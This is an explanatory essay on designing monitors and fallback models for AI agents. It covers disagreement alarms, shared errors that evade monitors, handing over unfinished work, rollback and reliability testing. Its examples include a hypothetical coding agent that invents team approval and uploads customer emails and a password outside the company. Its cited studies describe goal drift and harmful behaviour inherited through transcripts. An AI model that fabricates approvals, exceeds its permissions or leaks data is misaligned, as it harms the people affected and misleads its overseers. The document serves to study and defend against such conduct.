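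Many studies report only AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher alarm score than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect alarm gives 1. Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models. The mixed panel had a higher average AUROC on all ten sets of tasks, by up to 0.15. On the factual questions of HotpotQA, after discarding the most doubtful fifth of the answers, 69.2% of the rest were correct with the mixed panel and 66.2% with one model. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the mixed panel did worse, at 73.0% against 75.0%. Shared misconceptions would produce that result, though Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains there to the variety of acceptable answers.

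Their panel helped most where the primary model's answers hardly varied. A monitor that saves money by calling a second model only when the primary seems unsure would therefore skip the cases where the second model helps most.

Gorbett and Jana compared the cost of several alarms, using models with at most eight billion parameters.

| Alarm score | AUROC, general knowledge | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, school maths | Extra work |
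|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the second model whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | It reads the answer once |
| Second model's perplexity | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 | It reads the answer once |
| Second model's own answer differs | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 | It writes one answer |
| Ten answers from the primary, grouped by meaning | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 | The primary writes ten answers |

Perplexity works well on general knowledge for the little compute it takes, but for maths it is worth using more compute to have the second model solve the problem itself. The choice of second model also matters. When Qwen-7B checked trivia answers from Mistral-7B, which was about equally accurate, the AUROC of perplexity fell to 0.42, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that both models share.

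### When all the models make the same mistake

Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice for $4,200, which includes a $200 charge on the second page. A second model also reads the invoice, and the monitor compares the amount each model found.

| Case | Primary | Second model | Alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | $4,200 | $4,200 | No | Correct payment |
| Only the primary wrong | $2,400 | $4,200 | Yes | Error caught |
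| Only the second model wrong | $4,200 | $2,400 | Yes | False alarm |
| Both wrong in different ways | $2,400 | $42,000 | Yes | Error caught, but neither answer is usable |
| Both wrong in the same way | $4,000 | $4,000 | No | Error missed |

Gun explains the last case by writing each output as the sum of the true value, an error that all the models share, and an error specific to that model. Subtracting one output from another cancels the true value and the shared error, so no measure based on differences between the models can detect the shared error. If both models overlook the $200 charge and the primary also adds $5 by mistake, their answers differ by $5, although both are wrong by about $200.

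Gun demonstrated this with four open models that searched 15,600 annual reports of US companies for numerical limits in loan agreements. The first search covered only the main body of each report. Adding the attached loan contracts increased each model's share of flagged reports by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but changed the disagreement between any two models by at most 0.3 points. The models had been missing largely the same reports, so comparing their answers did not reveal the omissions.

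Other models then read some of the reports in full. They confirmed a limit in 138 of the 140 reports where all four models had found one, and found a limit in 16 of the 220 where all four had found none, or about 5% after weighting. All 16 misses came from rules that the four models shared, such as which passages they received and what the prompt asked for, so a fifth model under the same rules would probably not have helped. A monitor model should therefore get the original file rather than the excerpt the primary used, and preferably instructions that someone else wrote.

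Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions.

| Correlation between errors | Primary's errors caught | Right answers flagged | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The primary model is wrong 10% of the time. When an independent model agrees with it, the error rate falls to 1.2%, but if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 6%. The correlated models also disagree half as often as independent ones, which a designer could mistake for a sign of quality. Larger panels have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten AI judges with an average correlation of 0.21 gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

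On questions with many possible answers, two wrong models can still disagree and set off the alarm, although Kim and colleagues found that they choose the same wrong option more often than chance predicts. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested a panel of Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude and Kimi models. Its results imply that an alarm triggered by any disagreement would have caught about 91% of the majority's errors on the MATH-500 problems, 74% on the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 48% on the school maths problems of GSM8K. The panel was right on more than 95% of the problems in both maths sets despite this gap, so its accuracy does not show what share of its errors are unanimous. Some of the unanimous errors may instead be mistakes in the answer key.

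### What each threshold costs

An alarm that catches most failures can still be wrong nearly every time it goes off. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests lead to bad results, and disagreement between models flags 70% of those requests and 5% of the rest. It raises 70 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 72 is real.

A lower threshold catches more failures but requires more review. The rates for the other two thresholds are invented for comparison.

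| Threshold | Bad requests flagged | Good requests flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Review time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 1% | 40 | 999 | 52 hours |
| Middle | 70% | 5% | 70 | 4,995 | 253 hours |
| Low | 90% | 20% | 90 | 19,980 | 1,004 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle requires 6.7 more hours of review for each extra failure caught, while lowering it from middle to low requires 37.5. Spending 37.5 hours might be worthwhile to catch a command that can delete a company's data, but not to catch a spelling mistake. A system that handles both should have a separate threshold for each.

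Some false alarms come from the second model's ignorance. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had models review the work of other models and counted 1,995 false alarms. A keyword search attributed 187 of these to the reviewer's training, and in 136 of those the reviewer said that a real feature or tool did not exist. An older model is probably a poor judge of whether a feature or tool exists. Reviewers also labelled 55% of their false alarms "major" or "critical", against 70% of their true alarms, so severity labels help little in deciding what to check first.

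Other false alarms come from unclear cases. The 13 models in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disagreed most about texts that also divided human readers. An alarm on such a text is false in the sense that the primary model did nothing wrong, but a person may still want to see the text.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it runs only on the 5,065 flagged requests, confirms 90% of the bad ones and clears 95% of the good ones. That leaves 63 true alarms and about 250 false ones, so about one in five alarms is real. The second check needs to use different evidence from the first. If the odd wording that made the models disagree also causes errors in the second check, that check might clear only half of the good requests and leave about 2,500 false alarms.

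Disagreement between models can serve as the second check. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an AI verifier had accepted 14,274 medical claims, and experts reviewed 100 of them without knowing the verdicts. The experts found that 27.3% of the claims a second AI judge had disputed were wrong, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen ones. The 27.3% figure seems to come from only 11 claims. The published estimates also imply that the judge disputed only about 4% of the accepted claims, and that reviewing those would find roughly a third of the errors.

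Checking only the flagged requests misses the 30 bad ones on which the models agreed. A random audit is unlikely to find them either, because they are among almost 95,000 unflagged requests. A sample of 1,000 has only a 27% chance of including at least one.

New evidence can expose some of these shared errors. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), AI panels agreed unanimously on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam set, and 13.4% of those agreed answers were wrong. The panels then answered the questions again with documents that argued against the agreed answer. Across three exam sets, they changed 14.0% to 26.5% of their wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of their right ones. At those rates, 28% to 55% of the changed MedQA answers would have been wrong originally, so a change of answer is a useful alarm, but it misses most of the errors. Telling the models to play devil's advocate without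 new documents changed none of 746 agreed answers.

### Self-checks and voting

Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990), in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, compared disagreement with another alarm, the self-check. A self-check is code that tests whether a program's values make sense while it runs, for example whether an angle lies between 0 and 180 degrees. They asked 24 programmers to add self-checks to programs from the Knight and Leveson experiment. The programmers first wrote checks from the specification alone, then added more after reading the code.

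The self-checks revealed faults that Knight and Leveson had missed when they compared all the versions on a million inputs. Voting compares only final results, while a self-check can catch a wrong intermediate value even if the final answer is right.

But the programmers differed greatly in their ability to write useful checks. Some put a good check in the wrong place, and many checks reported errors that did not exist. Checks based on the specification alone worked less well than both kinds combined.

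An AI agent can have both alarms too. If an agent wrongly reports that it has moved every record to a new database, several models that read the report may all miss the error, but a short program that counts the records would show that some are missing. A second model might catch an email going to the wrong customer when nobody has written a check for that.

### What to do when the models disagree

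Following the majority is risky when the primary is the strongest model, because weaker models can outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%.

Voting is more promising for deciding when to raise the alarm. Suppose three monitors each flag 70% of the 100 bad requests and 5% of the good ones, and their errors are independent.

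| Rule | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Block if any monitor objects | 97 | 14,248 |
| Block if at least two object | 78 | 724 |
| Block if all three object | 34 | 12 |

When the three monitors' errors are independent, requiring two objections gives more true alarms and fewer false ones than a single monitor. If the monitors always reached the same verdict, every rule would give 70 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. Real monitors fall between these two cases, so a designer has to test the three together before choosing a rule.

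Blocking an action whenever any monitor objects means always taking the more cautious answer. This works for decisions with a harmless option, such as waiting before a deletion. It works less well for a payroll with a deadline. When two models recommend different doses of a drug, the safer dose could be either the higher or the lower one.

Handing every flagged request to the replacement can do more harm than good. With the middle threshold, a replacement that fails on 2% of ordinary requests would spoil about 100 of the 4,995 good ones and rescue at most 70 bad ones. After the second check, it would spoil about five and rescue up to 63. The replacement should also be a different model from the one whose disagreement raised the alarm, since otherwise that model's answer would be used every time the two disagreed.

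A fallback model's stronger reputation alone doesn't justify switching to it either. Ding tried sending GPQA questions to a larger GPT-4.1 model when a smaller one's answers varied. The best version of this scheme got 36% right, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 mini answered every question. The largest model was no more accurate than mini on these questions, so the scheme sent the hardest ones to a model with no advantage.

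A person can investigate a disagreement instead of choosing between the two answers, but only if the number of alarms is manageable. Reviewing the 313 alarms left after the second check would take about 16 hours. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) uses disagreement between two models to build a queue for specialists, and ordinary software checks whether each quoted passage appears on the website. The length of the queue measures the reviewers' workload, not the models' error rate. If the same kind of request keeps appearing in the queue and the reviewers also disagree about it, rewriting the instructions will probably help more than changing the model.

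## Making the switch and handing over unfinished work

When an alarm goes off in the middle of a job, the replacement takes over unfinished work. A recovery block restores the saved state before its alternative routine runs, but an AI agent may already have sent messages or changed files that other people use.

Suppose a coding agent is fixing an online shop's refund code. It edits twelve files and then uploads a log to an outside debugging website. The log contains 200 customers' email addresses and a database password. A monitor flags the upload just after it happens. By then a colleague has also changed two of the twelve files.

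| Step | Choices | Usual failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop pending actions | Pause them or cancel them | A queued job or a helper agent carries on | New actions in the log after the stop |
| Decide which state to trust | Current files, a checkpoint or the original | The fault is older than the checkpoint | The same error turns up in the restored files |
| Restore or repair | Put back saved copies, merge, or compensate | Restoring erases other people's work | A colleague's changes disappear |
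| Start the replacement | Full conversation, summary or files only | It continues the primary's mistake | It tries the flagged action again |
| Tell people | Everyone affected, or one person on call | Too many requests reach too few people | Waiting times climb |
| Decide on the primary's return | Automatic, after a review, or never | The system switches back and forth | Several switches within an hour |

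### Stopping everything the primary started

The stop program should cancel the agent's credentials first, because queued jobs can still run after the agent's process ends. It also has to stop any subagents the main agent has started. Bricken and colleagues point out that in Anthropic's API, only the agent that receives a refusal moves to the fallback model, and the others stay on the primary. That makes sense if one request was the problem, but not if the primary model itself is suspect.

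The stop can also interrupt an action partway through. Bricken and colleagues advise removing a half-written tool call from the conversation before the fallback model continues, because software can't parse it. A request sent just before the stop, with no reply on record, is harder to deal with because it may have taken effect, so someone has to check with the outside service before resending it. *MindForge* (2026) describes a system that resumes interrupted coding runs from the last point where both the record and the tool's result are complete.

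### Fallback actions that cause harm

On October 2, 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over. The robotaxi stopped, but it wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and then pulled over with her pinned underneath (Fortune, 2024). It dragged her 20 feet and severely injured her.

The *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarises Cruise's recall of the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise said that after some collisions the software could try to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still, and that the updated version would have kept the car stationary that day. Pulling over is often a sensible fallback because it clears the road. Here the car would have been safer staying still, but it moved because it had misjudged what it had hit.

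Staying still can be dangerous too. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, many of them in the middle of the road, after what police called a "system failure" (The Express Tribune (2026)). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang (2026)) reports that passengers were stranded for hours. Nobody was hurt, but online videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars.

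Neither action is safe everywhere, so the designer has to specify when each one applies and what evidence the system needs before it acts again after stopping. For a coding agent, the equivalent of the pull-over is an automatic clean-up. If the stop program immediately deleted the agent's temporary files, it might destroy the only copy of the uploaded log, and nobody would know which customers to warn. It is safer to freeze and copy everything before repairing anything.

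### Choosing a state to trust

The monitor reacted to the upload, but the fault may have started earlier. Suppose that after its third edit, the agent wrote in its notes that the team had approved sharing logs with the debugging website. Its fourth edit then removed the code that hides email addresses in logs. Restoring the code from just before the upload would keep that edit. The latest version worth trusting is the one after the third edit, and if nobody can tell when the fault began, the safest choice is the original code.

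Starting over wastes good work, but inheriting unfinished work can make a task harder. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tested three coding agents on tasks that each had solved from a clean start. When they started from earlier, unfinished work, they failed on 62% to 81% of those tasks. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, because an agent that solves a task once may fail on a second clean attempt, but chance is unlikely to explain most of them.

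### Undoing what can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must have the authority to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. The upload violates the last condition, whatever happens to the files.

| What the agent did | Can it be undone? | What to do |
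|---|---|---|
| Edited ten files that nobody else changed | Yes | Put back the saved copies |
| Edited a file in which the colleague later changed another paragraph | Yes | Remove only the agent's edit |
| Edited a file in which the colleague later changed the same line | Not automatically | Ask the colleague |
| Sent out the database password | No, but the password can be made useless | Change it, and check whether anyone used it |
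| Sent out customers' addresses | No | Ask the website to delete them, and warn the customers |

Waghmare and Sufi tested the file cases on small text files. Restoring the whole saved file erased the colleague's later work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs. When the changes were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to decide.

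A standard undo command can also remove the wrong change. In Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, programmers save each set of changes as a commit. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent make a commit, let a colleague add another, and then ran the documented command for undoing the latest commit. The command removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

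A checkpoint for an agent has to save the conversation and the files together, or the agent will remember work that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and also passes on a summary of the failed attempt. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini both finished more when they could rewind than when they carried on or started again with notes. But the system restores only the files in the agent's working folder, so it can't undo a request to an outside service. The agent also decides when to rewind and how far, which is better suited to honest mistakes than to a primary model that nobody trusts. After an alarm, a person or a separate program should choose the checkpoint.

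*MindForge* rebuilds the state by running the recorded tool calls again in a fresh copy of the environment. In the refund job, that would upload the log a second time. AgentRewind avoids this by reading the old results from its records.

The agent might still repeat the upload on its own after it resumes. An outside service can often recognise an exact duplicate, but *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents make slightly different calls after a restore, which these checks miss. The system therefore needs a list of completed outside actions that survives the restore, and it should compare new requests with that list by their effect, not their wording.

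Asking the agent to undo its own changes is a poor substitute for saved copies. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) concludes that agents that operate a computer through its screen seldom try to restore an earlier state unaided and cannot do so reliably. Ready-made rollback tools are also scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it looked for, and that undoing outside effects was rarer still.

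### What to give the replacement

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured how much a second model benefits from the first one's conversation. They interrupted coding agents partway through fixing real software bugs and switched between a weaker and a stronger model from the same company. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The table gives the share of bugs fixed. In every row except the last, the new model also kept the edited files.

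| What the new model received | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 69% | 68% | 66% | 81% |
| Summary by the old model | 72% | 69% | 67% | 80% |
| Summary by the new model | 70% | 69% | 64% | 80% |
| Edited files only | 72% | 80% | 61% | 75% |
| Nothing, so it started over | 79% | 84% | 55% | 64% |

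A stronger replacement model did best when it started over. For the Claude pair, this was also cheaper than continuing, at $0.90 per task against $1.61, even counting the abandoned work. A weaker replacement did best when given the stronger model's conversation or a summary of it. This is awkward for anyone who falls back to an older or weaker model, because the record that helps it most may contain the fault. Ganz and colleagues switched models at preset points, not after misbehaviour, so the benefit would probably be smaller after a real alarm.

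A replacement model can inherit the problem from the work it takes over. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise the profits of an imaginary investment fund while messages urged them to put the environment first. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, gradually gave in. Newer models held to the goal for 30 steps when they worked alone, but several drifted from it when they took over GPT-4o-mini's transcript. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal after the takeover. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

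In a related test, the fund's goal changed from cutting emissions to making a profit. Most of the models that took over invested new money to suit the new goal, but didn't sell the shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought for the old one. A replacement can therefore behave well after the handover without undoing the earlier damage. The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the models only had to rank patients, so it seems to depend on the task.

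Transcripts that contain plainly harmful work have a stronger effect. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that agents that did harm in 0% to 5% of normal tasks did so in 40% to 95% of cases after inheriting an unsafe run.

In the refund job, the replacement would read that the team had approved the debugging website and see an upload that apparently went well. Nothing in the transcript would show that the team had never given that approval, so the replacement might upload the next log for the same reason the primary did.

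Having the new model restate the history in its own words may weaken its predecessor's influence. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a model taking over a conversation picks up its predecessor's style. Most of the effect fades within two turns, but some lasts for at least twelve. A restatement removed most of this lasting effect in the more easily influenced models. These results concern only style, however, and a false claim about the team's approval could survive any amount of rewording.

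Leaving the conversation out of the handover is not enough if the primary model saved notes in the project folder. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes a supervisor program that restarts a crashed coding agent with a new conversation and prompts it to work out the situation from its files. This is a good way to recover from a crash, but after misbehaviour, a false note might be one of the first things the new agent reads.

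A safer package for the refund job would contain the user's original request, the restored files, the latest test results and a short warning that nobody has approved sending logs outside the company. Someone other than the primary should write the warning. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent also returns to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong, but that agent requests the rollback and gives the reason itself. The primary's transcript and notes should go to the people investigating the incident.

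The replacement also needs its own credentials, with fewer permissions than the primary had. It could start without internet access, editing a copy of the project, and get more access once the tests pass and a person has reviewed the changes. If the limits are too tight, a run of blocked actions will show it, and the monitor shouldn't treat those blocks as new misbehaviour.

### Telling people without overwhelming them

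The colleague has to settle the conflicting line, whoever is responsible for customer data has to deal with the upload, and the user needs to know that another model is finishing the job. Each message should cover what happened, what has already been undone and what the recipient needs to decide. This is manageable for one incident, but many systems may need help at once.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that these requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended when the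 car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The delays also affected emergency services. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was new. Each request was reasonable, but they all came at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

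A queue like this takes longer to clear than to build up. Suppose the helpers can answer 10 requests a minute and normally get 4. If 30 a minute arrive for 15 minutes, 300 people or cars will be waiting, and the last in line will wait half an hour. Once requests fall back to 4 a minute, the helpers will need 50 minutes to clear the queue. In San Francisco, most reports of blocked roads and similar incidents came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

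Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that one decision covers many cars and fewer need to send requests. Clearing a jam may also need central planning, since Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others.

A replacement model can be overwhelmed in the same way. Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests a minute and normally sends 0.5% of them, or 50, to the replacement. If a faulty update made the monitor flag 10%, the replacement would receive 1,000. When Anthropic's fallback model is overloaded, the API returns a refusal. If programs all retried immediately, they would add to the load. The designer should keep spare capacity, spread out the retries and decide in advance which jobs can wait.

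### Infrastructure that both systems need

Because the San Francisco power cut also hit some of Waymo's own buildings, the company began returning cars to its depot at about 3 p.m. The outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The outage therefore increased the need for remote help while threatening the means of providing it.

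For AI agents, the shared part might be a data centre, a login service or the account that pays for both models. Suppose the primary and the replacement are each unavailable 0.1% of the time. If their outages were independent, both would be down 0.0001% of the time. If half of each system's downtime comes from a login service they share, both are down at least 0.05% of the time, which is 500 times as often. Using models from different companies doesn't prevent these shared outages.

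Problems can also spread from one system to the other through shared infrastructure. Wu and colleagues started two copies of a common coding-agent environment in separate containers, which are meant to keep programs apart. By default both containers joined the same network, and one could read data from the other. The primary may therefore still be able to reach a replacement that runs in its own container.

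### Letting the primary return

If the system uses the same threshold for switching away and switching back, small changes in the risk score can make it alternate between the two models. Suppose a monitor scores risk from 0 to 100 and switches at 70. A job whose score moves between 65 and 75 could cause six switches in an hour. If each handover takes five minutes, half the hour is lost, and each handover could also lose or corrupt work.

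One remedy is a wider gap between the thresholds for leaving the primary and returning to it, as in the Neural Simplex rover. For example, the system could switch away at 70 but return only below 40. Another is a minimum time on the replacement, perhaps 30 minutes, which could double after each further alarm. After three alarms, only a person should be able to restore the primary. These measures also keep the user on a weaker model for longer after a false alarm.

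Neither remedy works if the cause is still there. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* warns that after a user switches back, the conversation may fall back again if it still contains the flagged request. Waiting doesn't help, but editing the message often does. An attacker may also try to trigger a fallback, so the replacement must be safe to rely on for as long as the alarm lasts.

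A low risk score after the switch can also be misleading. The rover's distance from an obstacle doesn't depend on which controller is in charge, but an agent's risk score does. Half an hour of low scores shows that the replacement is behaving well, but gives little information about the primary. To learn about the primary, the designer can let it keep proposing actions while the replacement does the work, as in Neural Simplex.

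Handing the job back carries its own risks, even if the handover to the replacement went smoothly. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested nine models in every order and found that a switch can be harmful in one direction but harmless, or even helpful, in the other.

The primary should stay off the refund job until someone finds out why it said the team had approved the website. If the claim came from an outdated line in the project's instructions, the replacement could make the same mistake, and correcting that line may be enough to let the primary return. If the primary made the claim up, a waiting period won't fix the problem, and the shop should keep that model away from customer data.

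## Testing the arrangement before relying on it

Whether a fallback is worth having depends largely on the monitor's catch rate and the replacement's conditional failure rate, and both must be measured on the systems that will be deployed.

An insurer might use an AI agent to settle 100,000 small travel claims a year. A classifier monitors the agent, and if the classifier raises an alarm, a model from another developer takes over the claim. An assessor has to decide whether the insurer can rely on this arrangement.

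### Deciding what counts as a repair

The assessor should write down which failures matter before seeing any results, since it is tempting to excuse a near miss afterwards. The insurer cares about settlements that are wrong by more than $20 and medical records sent to the wrong person. The assessor should count these separately, because leaked records are rarer than wrong settlements and, unlike them, can't be undone.

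The assessor must also decide whether a safe stop counts as a repair. A reasonable rule would count it as one if a clerk can finish the claim within two days.

The checking itself needs to be tested. Nogueira and colleagues made small changes to correct programs and found that their test cases caught 86% of the changes on average (some of the uncaught changes made no difference to the output). The assessor can secretly add wrong settlements to the ones that reviewers read. If the reviewers spot only 80% of them, a failure rate that looks like 1 in 10,000 may really be 1 in 8,000.

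### Running both models on the same cases

The primary and the replacement should both attempt every test case, whether or not the monitor raises an alarm. The test cases could be, for example, a random sample of 6,000 of last year's claims.

| | Replacement right | Replacement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Primary right | 5,838 | 102 |
| Primary wrong | 42 | 18 |

The primary fails on 60 claims (1%) and the replacement on 120 (2%). Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of joint failures with what chance would produce:

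expected joint failures = F₁ × F₂ / T

standard deviation = √(F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)))

Here F₁ and F₂ are the two failure counts and T is the number of cases. If the failures were independent, we would expect 60 × 120 / 6,000 = 1.2 joint failures, with a standard deviation of 1.08. The 18 observed joint failures are 15 times the expected number and 15.6 standard deviations above it, so the failures are clearly not independent. The conditional failure rate is 18/60, or 30%. With so few failures, the true rate could be from about 19% to 43%.

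A small test can make dependent failures look independent. If each model fails on five of 500 claims and they never fail on the same one, the result is consistent with independence, under which the expected number of joint failures is only 0.05. But it is also consistent with one model failing on as many as 45% of the claims the other gets wrong.

Sorting the cases by type helps explain the overlap. Suppose 600 of the 6,000 claims include documents in a foreign language, and these claims account for 50 of the primary's failures and 90 of the replacement's. Chance alone would produce 50 × 90 / 600 = 7.5 joint failures among these claims and almost none among the rest. That leaves about ten joint failures with a narrower cause, perhaps a form that both models misread.

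The cases must also resemble real work. Nogueira and colleagues started with 1,651 programming problems and dropped 824 as too hard and 342 as too easy, because a problem that nearly every program passes or fails shows little about which programs fail together. That makes sense for comparing models, but the failure rates on the remaining problems don't describe ordinary use. An assessor who adds difficult cases should report the results for those cases separately.

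### How many cases are enough

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so after 3,000 trials with no joint failures, the assessor can be 95% confident that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

| Rate to show with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With three failures |
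|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 | 775 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 7,750 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 77,500 |

The assessor should fix the number of trials in advance, because continuing until the result looks good makes it too easy to pass.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a similar table from IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics. For a system that acts only on demand, 30,000 failure-free demands give 95% confidence that it meets the standard's second-highest safety level, and 46,000 give 99%.

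Even a good system can fail such a test. A system that fails on average once in 30,000 trials has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000.

### Testing only on known failures

Testing the replacement only on cases where the primary has already failed takes far fewer trials than testing both on representative cases. If the replacement handles 60 such cases without failing, its failure rate on them is below 5% with 95% confidence. If the primary fails on 1% of claims, the joint failure rate would then be below 1 in 2,000. Showing this directly would take 6,000 representative trials without a joint failure. If the replacement fails on three of the 60 cases, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to 12%.

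These limits assume that the 60 cases are a fair sample of the failures the replacement will have to handle. They may not be, because people notice some failures more easily than others. Failures that testers provoked by attacking the primary are also a biased sample, since an attack tuned to one model often works less well on another.

Repeated examples of the same fault also weaken the test. Suppose the 60 cases come from only six faults, and the replacement either handles a fault every time or never does. The test then amounts to six trials, and the upper limit is 39% instead of 5%. The assessor should therefore count distinct faults as well as cases.

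A partial check is to choose the replacement using, for example, failures up to the end of June, then test it on failures from July onwards. If it does much worse on the later failures, the original estimate was too optimistic. Another check is to leave out one whole kind of failure when choosing the replacement, then test it on that kind. Neither check covers a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

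### Why testing can't show extremely low failure rates

Aircraft makers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed why no feasible test can establish this. If an assessor knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, then:

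chance of running another t hours without failing = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the most frequent ones appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total running time rose almost twelvefold. Other evidence, such as a developer's good record, can justify more confidence than testing alone, but only if it is very strong.

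In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion and applied it to joint failures. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of continuous testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An assessor who took the absence of joint failures as proof of independence would expect a vote among three versions to fail three times in 100 million hours. The true rate would be more than 300 times as high.

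Testing is more practical for systems that act rarely. In Butler and Finelli's example, testing a system that acts ten times a second would take over a million years, on average, to produce the first failure. If the system acted once a month and each test took a tenth of a second, it would take 16 days.

AI agents fall somewhere in between, because an assessor can run many copies at once. At $2 a claim, 30,000 test claims would cost $60,000. If a person needed five minutes to check each result, checking them all would take 2,500 hours. A test for a rate of one in a million would cost 100 times as much. Most companies could afford the first test but not the second.

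Daniels and Tudor doubt that such statistics mean much for software, because the statistics assume the same chance of failure on every run. A program with a 16-bit counter, for example, might work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. Littlewood and Strigini's approach still seems reasonable when cases arrive unpredictably and each run starts afresh. But the objection matters for an agent that keeps notes between jobs. Testing it from 30,000 fresh starts would not show how it behaves after three months of accumulated notes, so some test runs need to be as long as real use.

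For harm that must be rarer than any affordable test can show, the designer needs a simple control that engineers can prove correct.

### Making the primary fail on purpose

Waiting for natural failures is slow, so engineers also plant faults, a method called fault injection. In *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*, Chen and May (2014) used it to estimate how often two versions of a program would fail together. They planted faults in each version, recorded which inputs made it fail, and combined the results. The estimate depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones and how likely each fault is.

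With an AI agent, fault injection is most useful for testing the alarm and the handover. Each method below tests a different part of the arrangement and should run on copies of the real systems.

| What the tester does | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the agent's next action with a recorded bad one | Alarm, stop and handover | New kinds of bad action |
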